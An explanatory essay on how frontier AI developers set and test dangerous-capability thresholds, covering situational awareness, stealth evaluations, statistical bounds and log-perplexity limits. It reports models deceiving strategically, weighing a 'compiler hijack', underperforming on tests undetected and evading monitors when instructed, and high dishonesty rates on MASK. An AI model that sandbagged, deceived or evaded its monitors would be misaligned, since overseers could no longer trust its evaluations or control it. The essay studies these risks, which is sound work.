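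The two definitions also pick out different abilities. A model could solve "Max Tokens" while knowing little about how developers train models and without considering whether it was being tested. Another might describe its training in detail and recognise most tests, but never think to look at its configuration file. Evaluators who disagree about whether a model is situationally aware may therefore just be using different definitions. Google DeepMind's definition is more relevant to a threshold about undermining human control, since an agent would have to deal with the systems around it to cause that harm. But it is little help in judging whether the company's other tests are trustworthy, which depends more on whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

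Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro fifty attempts at the tasks, with software that prompted it to plan, reason in writing and reflect on its work. The model solved three of the eleven. It did noticeably better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, one about reading logs and one about approved directories, and performed similarly on the rest. The company ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and used its general capability tests to argue that the final version was not materially different.

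### From three out of eleven to "not reached"

The threshold in force at the time was Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. A model reaches it if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 2 if Google DeepMind could not detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The company determined that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

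This wording makes the burden of proof part of the threshold, because a model reaches the level if evaluators cannot rule out the danger. Other frameworks have a separate rule for cases of doubt. Under this wording, two evaluators with the same scores could disagree about whether a model has reached the level only because one requires more evidence to rule out the danger.

Google DeepMind gets from the scores to its finding by arguing that a model pursuing aims of its own could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness or better and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. A low awareness score could therefore be enough to keep a model below the threshold, but even a model that solved all eleven awareness tasks would stay below it if it was poor at avoiding oversight. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth tasks, so the company could have reached the same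 finding without the awareness score.

If the awareness score had been decisive, Google DeepMind would have had to say how much awareness is "basic". Three tasks out of eleven might count, since the model did sometimes work out its circumstances and use them. Another evaluator might require most of the tasks, or consider only the two or three most relevant to sabotage. Google DeepMind stated that the model "lacks the competencies required" on both halves, but it set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at these levels because, it said, research in this area is still at an early stage.

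The company's own work on misuse is more definite. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind "maps" each misuse threshold to "some concrete, measurable score". In cyberattack tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above an alert threshold, a warning mark that prompts a closer look. Google DeepMind then tried it on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, and the company determined that it was below the critical level. Measurable scores let outsiders see which result led to the closer look and which one settled the matter, even if they think the new challenges were too hard to be a fair test.

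An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), questions both the argument and its lack of a pass mark. It examined the version that Phuong and colleagues had applied to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one was meant to show that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers checked the sources cited for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. They concluded that these sources show that awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, but do not show that "basic" is the right place to draw the line.

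They also looked for cases of severe harm that required little stealth. One was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Another was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because their definition of severe harm starts at losses of $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single change can do severe damage once it has passed ordinary checks. A model trying to cause such damage might need only one opportunity. If so, a model could be dangerous while doing badly on most of the tasks.

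Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company clearly relied on the awareness and stealth results. Outside testers found that this model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in some limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". The company had chosen the tasks, run them and interpreted the scores itself, and it used that interpretation to set aside the outside testers' most worrying finding.

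### The tracked level and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind has since changed the threshold. Under misalignment, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists one tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which seems to have replaced the two instrumental reasoning levels. Tracked levels concern significant harm, whereas critical levels concern severe harm.

The change means that less depends on whether a model is judged to have reached the awareness level. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its critical levels, but its framework does not commit to setting them for tracked levels. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, while one that reaches a tracked level needs only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. The company may also release a model that has reached the awareness level if it judges that the model is "very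 unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm. If the company found that a model was aware enough to be dangerous, it would then have to judge what the model is inclined to do, which is no easier to test. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The first prominent case under the new level is Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states in its summary that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without the company's added safeguards, which include a system for monitoring agents. Argon is no longer Google's newest model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests on AI models, lists a report on Gemini 4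 Neon dated 18 November 2026.

Eleven months earlier, the company had said that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, so the statement about Argon suggests a real change. It is hard to tell how large the change is, because the level is different and "approaching" has no fixed meaning. Under version 3.1, a model that has not reached any level poses an acceptable risk, while one that has reached a level needs further assessment. A model that may be approaching a level fits neither description. Google DeepMind cautiously added safeguards anyway, but its statement would be compatible with almost any score.

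In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Argon also seems much more likely than its predecessors to recognise when it is being tested. He thinks it is unclear how much this affects the results, because the evidence points both ways. He also complains that the report often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant.

He also quotes a remark by the model. Argon had been considering what it called a compiler hijack, and wrote that it must not go ahead because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. In Berglund and colleagues' terms, this is self-locating knowledge in use, because the model applies a general fact about AI research to its own next action. Tasks about configuration files would be unlikely to detect this form of awareness. But one remark is weak evidence. Models learn from a great deal of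 writing about deceptive AI, and Argon might have produced the sentence without it affecting what the model did next. To test this, evaluators could remove such remarks from the model's reasoning and see whether it then behaves differently.

### How much a score can settle

Recognising tests seems the easiest part of situational awareness to score, because each answer is right or wrong, but the score has to cover real conversations as well as tests. Suppose evaluators show a model 100 transcripts of tests and 100 of real use. It correctly identifies 90 of the tests but also mistakes 60 of the real conversations for tests. It has then classified 90 + 40 = 130 of the 200 transcripts correctly, or 65%, while a model that called everything a test would score 50%. Berglund and colleagues' second condition accounts for this by requiring a model to identify both tests and real use correctly.

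Even a properly balanced score depends on the tests as well as the model. Berglund and colleagues note that if the texts from two stages are identical, no model can tell them apart, so they require recognition only where it is possible. If a company replaced its crude tests with realistic ones, recognition scores would fall even though its models had not changed, so a threshold of, say, 80% correct would be a poor measure of a model's awareness. It would be more useful to know how often a model recognises the tests on which a determination depends. Google DeepMind seems to have done something like this for Argon, since its report discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

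Coverage is a harder problem for the practical tasks, because eleven tasks can sample only a few of the circumstances that an agent might exploit. In a company's real systems, permissions are messier and a mistake may alert someone. Barrett and colleagues also complained that the safety case did not specify whether the "AI model" included additions such as tools and long-term memory, which might let a model solve tasks it now fails.

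In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro left eight of the eleven tasks unsolved. Models may soon solve most of them, because developers have a commercial reason to build agents that know their own limits and permissions. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer's own engineers are therefore working to undermine any safety case that depends on a model lacking awareness. They recommend that such a case state in advance which behaviour would make it invalid. Once models solve most of the tasks, the company could write harder ones, as it did for cyberattacks. A model would then fail again, but its scores could not establish whether the harder tasks marked the point where danger begins, and so whether the model was still below the threshold.

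Phuong and colleagues released their tasks, which lets others check the work but also means the tasks may end up in the training data of later models. In most fields this spoils a test, but here the effect is less clear. A model that recalls a paper about a test, realises that it is now taking that test and acts accordingly is showing the awareness that Berglund and colleagues were concerned about, while a model that has only memorised the right setting for "Max Tokens" is not. Evaluators could separate the two by changing the details of the task so that the memorised answer fails but knowing that this is a test still helps.

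Comparisons with people work for only some parts of situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a situationally aware model would understand model development as well as a human machine-learning engineer does. Evaluators could measure that by asking engineers and models the same questions. People can also sort transcripts into tests and real use, but they would be judging someone else's situation, while the model would be judging its own.

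Comparing models with people does not work for self-locating knowledge. If evaluators ask a person whether she is a language model, the true answer is no. To give the answer that is correct for a model, she has to pretend to be one, and her score then reflects how well she can imagine a model's circumstances. An ordinary person might do badly without lacking self-awareness, and an AI engineer might do well because of what she knows from her job. A model that outscored both would be better than they are at answering questions about models. Evaluators could instead ask people about their own circumstances, such as who employs them and what they are allowed to do, but these questions would differ from the ones the model answered, so the two scores would not be comparable.

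Google DeepMind's argument avoids this difficulty because it requires only "basic" awareness. The comparison with top humans applies only to stealth, where a person could attempt much the same task as the model. The company could therefore set a pass mark for awareness without any human score, by naming the tasks a model would have to solve before it could undermine oversight.

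## The objection that tests cannot show a capability is absent

Gemini 3 Pro failed eight of Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tasks, and the company took this as evidence that the model lacked the ability. Critics think this kind of inference is unsafe. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail a task it can do because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or because it deliberately underperformed. Test scores are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do, but a company needs an upper bound to show that a model is below a threshold.

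A company does not have to prove that a capability is absent if it applies its safeguards whenever it cannot rule the capability out. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025, but the practice has drawbacks.

### Why failure proves less than success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing of the current kind would not solve the problem. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Their main point is that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have seen the best a model can do. Further training, better scaffolding or a new way of prompting might let it succeed at a task it has always failed.

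The best example for this objection is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. In one test of hacking skill, it exploited only 5% of flaws of a common type. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A company with a 50% threshold would have placed the model far below it after the first test and well above it after the second.

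Elicitation can also go wrong by accident. In 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web and run code, when the agent apparently stopped working through long chains of searches and reasoning and began answering after one short step. According to OpenAI, it then scored below o3, an older model, on two sets of biology questions. SecureBio had o3's scores for comparison, so the drop was noticeable. Without them, evaluators could easily have mistaken the fault for a lack of ability.

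Passing a test isn't quite conclusive either. OpenAI warns that a model with web access may find test answers online, and its score would then overstate what it can work out for itself. Barnett and Thiergart add that test tasks may be poor proxies for real ones, so a lower bound based on test results may not apply to the ability named in the threshold.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay in a series published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse companies of treating lower bounds on a model's abilities as upper bounds. They quote published frameworks and add, in braces, words they think the companies left out. Where Google DeepMind promised safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, they insert "assessed as" before "reaching", because a company can respond only to abilities it has noticed. They also found that under OpenAI's first framework,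 of December 2023, staff could investigate and overrule a false alarm but had no means of detecting a capability that the tests had missed.

A model's failures on tests are some evidence that it lacks a capability, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. Nobody needs a formal upper bound to know that the language models of 2019 could not do a researcher's job. The difficulty arises when a model is near a threshold, because a modest improvement in elicitation could change the finding.

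The strength of the objection also depends on who would be using the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse, because evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators can have advantages that an amateur lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose much of this lead if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the worry is a model that pursues aims of its own, evaluators have no human attacker to outdo, and the model might use abilities that no person had managed to bring out. Thresholds for situational awareness concern this danger, so the objection is strongest for them.

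### What thirty failures can show

Suppose evaluators run a model on a task 30 times and it never succeeds. Its true success rate, p, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95% confidence, the model's success rate is therefore at most 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which here gives 3/30 = 10%.

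To bring the bound down to 1%, evaluators need enough failures, n, that 0.99^n is at most 0.05. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so they need 299 runs with no successes.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails every run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
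| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically nil |

At a success rate of 1%, someone who could easily make 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters more for a cyberattack, where the attacker can often see immediately whether an attempt worked, than for a weapon that takes months to build.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to eight sets of prompts used to test whether a model will produce harmful text. Seven of the sets have at least 299 prompts, enough for a bound of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a bound of 0.1%. A model that produces harmful text once per thousand prompts on average would have a 73.1% chance of producing none on one of the sets, which has 313 prompts. The calculation also applies to capability evaluations, where one run of a long programming or research task costs far more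 than one prompt.

The bound's 95% confidence level means that if evaluators applied the method repeatedly, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, points out that the bound does not give the probability that the true rate is low. Evaluators must also fix the number of runs in advance, and the runs must be independent. If all 30 runs used the same faulty tool, they may all have failed for the same reason, in which case the evaluators have learned little more than from one run.

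Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the tasks and elicitation that the evaluators used. Three hundred failures by GPT-4 Turbo with its original tools would have justified an upper bound of 1% on its success rate with that set-up, but would not have shown what the model could do with better scaffolding. Running one task many times also doesn't measure performance on other tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google DeepMind's 13 simulated cyberattacks. If these had been a random sample of realistic attacks, the result would have been compatible with the model completing up to 21% of such attacks. Nobody has a list of all realistic attacks to sample from, so even this loose bound depends on assuming that the 13 were representative.

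OpenAI calculated error margins for ChatGPT agent by repeatedly resampling the attempts the model had already made, and it cautions that these margins can be too narrow when scores are near 0%. If all 30 attempts at a task fail, for example, every resample also consists of 30 failures, so the range runs from 0% to 0%, whereas the ordinary formula gives an upper limit of 9.5%.

Medical researchers have long dealt with results of this kind. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Similar questions apply to tests of a model, but a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

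### Failing on purpose

A model could deliberately do badly on a test. It would have to recognise the test, have some aim that a low score would serve, and fail in a way that looked natural. A model with evaluation awareness meets the first condition, but not necessarily the other two.

For most thresholds, the ability being tested is different from the ability to hide it. If a model does badly on virology tests, evaluators can try to show with other tests that it lacks the situational awareness to fake the result. This argument is circular when the threshold is itself about situational awareness. A low score might mean that the model has little awareness, or that it has enough to foresee the consequences of a high score and underperform deliberately, so low scores become less trustworthy as awareness increases.

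An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached an awareness threshold, and that a model below the threshold always fails the test. If a model above the threshold would hide its ability one time in ten, a failure lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%. If it would hide its ability half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 11%, and if it would always do so, the chance stays at 20%. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model with a reason to fail once probably has the same reason every time.

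The problem is smaller for weak models. Faking failure convincingly takes skill, so a model that also does poorly on users' ordinary tasks is probably just weak.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, judged that unprompted underperformance on tests did not yet seem a significant risk. Some models could manipulate test results when told to, but only in basic ways. That report predates the latest models, and by September 2026 the ability had clearly grown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on tests without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found the model less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, one of the main places evaluators look for signs of deception.

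These findings concern what Astra can do when instructed. They do not show that it has ever chosen on its own to fail a test, and OpenAI found that it stayed within its limits better than its predecessor did. But that finding also comes from tests, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, its published safety report, that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results can show.

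Evaluators could respond by training a model on the tasks in question, so that it displays whatever ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of good performance, but not for abilities that no person has. If they are right, thresholds set at a human level have an advantage, because people can demonstrate the work of an entry-level researcher but not that of the superhuman research scientist in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The method is less suited to situational awareness, because training a model to notice facts about its own circumstances might create the ability evaluators are trying to detect.

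Collman and colleagues raise the possibility that a capability can be detected only briefly, before models learn to conceal it, or not at all. They say nobody can currently rule this out, and the evidence from Astra does not settle the question.

### Acting as if a model has reached the threshold

Anthropic reversed the burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold to do without them. But it had improved on some of the tests, so Anthropic decided to have the protections ready for its next frontier model,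 even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on several of these tests, and some outside experts who probed it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections, and it released the model with them in place while it continued to evaluate whether they were required. It added that this determination takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

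Anthropic presented this as a voluntary precaution, but its rule for doubtful cases seems to have required it. The rule still allowed negative findings, since Anthropic judged that another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, was not near the threshold.

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as High.

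The uncertainty came from mixed test results. On 350 questions about laboratory problems in virology, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. The threshold is about people without laboratory experience, but Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a news report from the time, notes that experts saw substantial potential for the agent to help users, particularly those who already had such experience.

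OpenAI based its decision on a trend. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and although each recent improvement looked minor, enough minor improvements would eventually take a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sensible when a threshold has no precise cutoff. A company that checks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last could find that none of them is, and still end up with a very dangerous model.

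Outside reactions were mostly favourable. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that AI developers should take. AI Lab Watch observed in *ChatGPT Agent* that the system scored much like o3, and that OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. The safeguards included training the agent to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review, according to Fortune (2025).

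Once safety depends on safeguards, a company has to show that nobody can get past them, which is another claim about absence. Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks before the release, which OpenAI then fixed. Fixing them makes the system safer, but it cannot show that no others exist. Reversing the burden of proof is still an improvement, because an attacker then needs both a capable model and a way past its safeguards.

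The phrase "cannot rule out" also needs its own standard. Taken literally, it applies to every model, because no finite number of failures brings the upper bound to zero. Collman and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind's use of the phrase for this reason, and suggested that the company could easily fix the problem by naming a level of confidence.

### Safety margins and early warnings

Companies can also allow for missed capabilities by acting before test scores reach the level they consider dangerous. Suppose experts believe the danger begins at 60% on some test, and a company thinks better elicitation could add 15 points to a model's score and that its models will gain another 10 points before the next round of testing. It would then act at 60 − 15 − 10 = 35%. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, for example, are meant to give warning when a model could reach a critical level before the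 company next runs its tests.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques and treating test results as valid only for a limited time, because users often find ways to get more out of a model within months of its release. It also describes an indirect way to rule out danger. If a new model scores consistently lower than one that a company has already judged safe, the new model is probably safe too. The comparison is most convincing if many people have used the older model for a long time without finding the feared capability. It helps least with the most advanced models, which have no stronger predecessor to compare them with.

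A margin is reliable only if the estimates used to set it are. Barnett and Thiergart argue that companies have little reason to assume that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that a model passes through it between rounds of testing, or both may appear at the same time. Better elicitation could also raise a model's performance on the warning test and on the dangerous task at once. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 66 points, far more than the 25 points allowed for in the example above.

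That may be close to a worst case. Companies now routinely test models with good scaffolding, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves think future models may depend on it less. A company could also set its margin by retesting its older models with the latest techniques and measuring how much their scores had risen since release. This would not protect it against an unprecedented jump, but outsiders could check whether the margin was at least as large as past gains.

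### The cost of false alarms

With any margin, a company will apply safeguards to some models that do not need them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the cost of the safeguards compares with the harm from a missed danger. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, and the safeguards would prevent it completely, the company should apply them whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 100. If the required response cost a fifth as much as the harm, the chance would have to be above 1 in 5.

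The drawbacks in the two 2025 cases seem to have been fairly minor. Anthropic expected its new filters to block some legitimate requests and require a moderate amount of extra computing, and it planned exemptions for vetted users with a genuine need. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same reasoning to testing, arguing that missing a dangerous capability is worse than running some unnecessary tests.

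When precautions are a small burden, it is also easy to leave open whether a model has the capability. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5's reasoning model, again citing a lack of "definitive evidence". In August 2026, the company was still "treating" its newest general release as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Users get the protection either way, but when a company gives the same label to one model after another, nobody can tell from the label which models have the capability.

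False alarms are much more disruptive at higher levels. Few companies would halt development, as OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires, just because they could not rule out a capability. Barnett and Thiergart want companies to do roughly this, and propose conservative limits that stop development when a test raises an alarm, until the company can make a principled case for safety. They also expect pressure to give way, including the argument that the science of testing is too immature to justify a halt. With Astra, OpenAI took a middle course and strengthened its controls while still unsure about the Critical level for cyberattacks.

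Collman and colleagues ask companies to publish how often they expect their tests to miss dangers and raise false alarms, and what balance between the two they would accept. These figures would be rough, but they would show whether a company that claims to be cautious actually is.

Companies that reverse the burden of proof still need some negative findings. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections, its policy required it to establish that the model did not need the stricter protections of the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic relied partly on tests that are open to the same objection. It had more room for error, because a model that might just have reached one threshold is probably some distance from the next, but that distance was an estimate.

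## The proposal to replace human comparisons with fixed numbers

A company that defines a threshold as a score on a named test does not have to decide whether a model matches a researcher or is aware of its situation. Anyone with the test result can tell whether the model has reached the threshold. Magic and xAI use public benchmarks this way in their safety frameworks. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed going further by setting industry-wide limits based on log-perplexity, the measure of prediction error that developers track during training.

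### Limits on benchmark scores

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a numerical trigger for testing in its AGI Readiness Policy. If a newly trained model exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming competitions, Magic would begin a full programme of tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy still described those capabilities in words. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Magic's level for biological weapons, at which a model gives "expert-level guidance" that lets a non-expert make a pandemic agent.

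METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, uses a score in a similar way. A company runs only low-cost tests while its models stay below a "General Capability Threshold". The idea is that a model much weaker than those already in wide use is unlikely to bring a new danger. Programming contests can serve this purpose without resembling weapons work, because they only have to show roughly how capable the model is overall.

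A fixed trigger goes out of date as other companies' models improve. Magic chose 50% based on the best public models of 2024, and leading models have long since passed it. METR still listed the policy in December 2025, when a model could score well above 50% and still be far behind the best models. The trigger would still lead to too much testing rather than too little, but it would no longer distinguish the models that most need testing.

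xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, turned a score into a condition of release. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Evaluators put a model in a situation where it has some incentive to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the answers. xAI also set a limit for biology and chemistry, under which a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. These limits concern what a model tends to do and how well its safeguards work, so they are not strictly capability thresholds. They are still a useful example of what can happen to a published number.

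xAI soon released a model that was over the MASK limit. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the rule made no exception for how people would use a model. The same essay, as posted on LessWrong, added that xAI had not disclosed whether the model met the limit on restricted queries.

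The next major model, Grok 4.1, came very close to the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error around 49% is about 3 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could have been slightly above 50%. xAI's rule did not specify whether the limit applied to the measured rate or the true one, which a fixed limit needs to do when results are this close.

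| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI kept the wording of the limit when it revised its framework in December 2025, but it later changed the test. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. xAI gave no rate for the mode in which several copies of Grok 4.20 work together, because the test interferes with the copies' instructions.

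The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, later changed the grading too. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, MASK-Rectified does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, since playing a role isn't lying, but it means that a rate of 1.90% under the new grading is not comparable to a limit of 50% under the old one.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 dropped the limit on MASK and contains no other numerical threshold. The company's decisions now reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is close to OpenAI's wording. In August, SpaceXAI stated that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, but outsiders cannot check this because the framework gives no figures.

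### How log-perplexity works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The result is called a base model, which has not yet had the further training that makes it follow instructions or reason at length before answering.

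At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators take a text that the model has not trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If there are N tokens and these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity L is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

For example, suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Then

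L = −(1/4) × (ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1) ≈ 4.605/4 ≈ 1.15

Perplexity is e^L, which is about 3.2 here, so the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the last token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, L would fall to about 0.80. A perfect predictor would have an L of 0.

This measure avoids several problems that make it hard to show that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators do not need to find the best prompt or build scaffolding, because they read the probabilities directly. They also do not need an answer key or a human baseline. Deliberate underperformance seems less likely in a base model, whose training has mostly rewarded accurate prediction. A company can also measure log-perplexity during training and stop before the model crosses a limit.

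### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use log-perplexity to compare their models and set shared limits. In his view, pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning mostly bring it out. He expects benchmarks to keep going out of date, as those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 did when models saturated them around the time of GPT-4. A measure of prediction such as log-perplexity can be used unchanged from one generation of models to the next.

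He supported this with OpenAI's scores, which the company had previously kept private. The perplexities in the following table are calculated from his figures, assuming, as is usual, that those figures use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
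| A later model, which he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.1 | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

The mathematical results matter most to Pachocki's argument. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model at about 0.76, that model began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would then be finding ways to train better AI, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring work would speed up enough to keep pace.

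Companies usually approach this danger by asking how much of human researchers' work AI can take over. Pachocki thinks they could miss a sudden improvement that came from a few good ideas about pretraining while people still did much of the other work. A limit on log-perplexity would apply however the company achieved the improvement. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests as their log-perplexity falls, which is another reason to want a measure that does not depend on how they behave when tested.

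He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI has so far offered a scale, but Pachocki did not give a figure for the first limit. He expects new capabilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but did not propose stopping there. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify what the milestone is, how developers would measure it, or who would verify it.

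Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, soon published a score on this scale of 0.819 for the company's model MAI-2 Base, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suleyman called the score "in the same ballpark" as that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use its test text and already used the same tokenizer.

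### What the scores depend on

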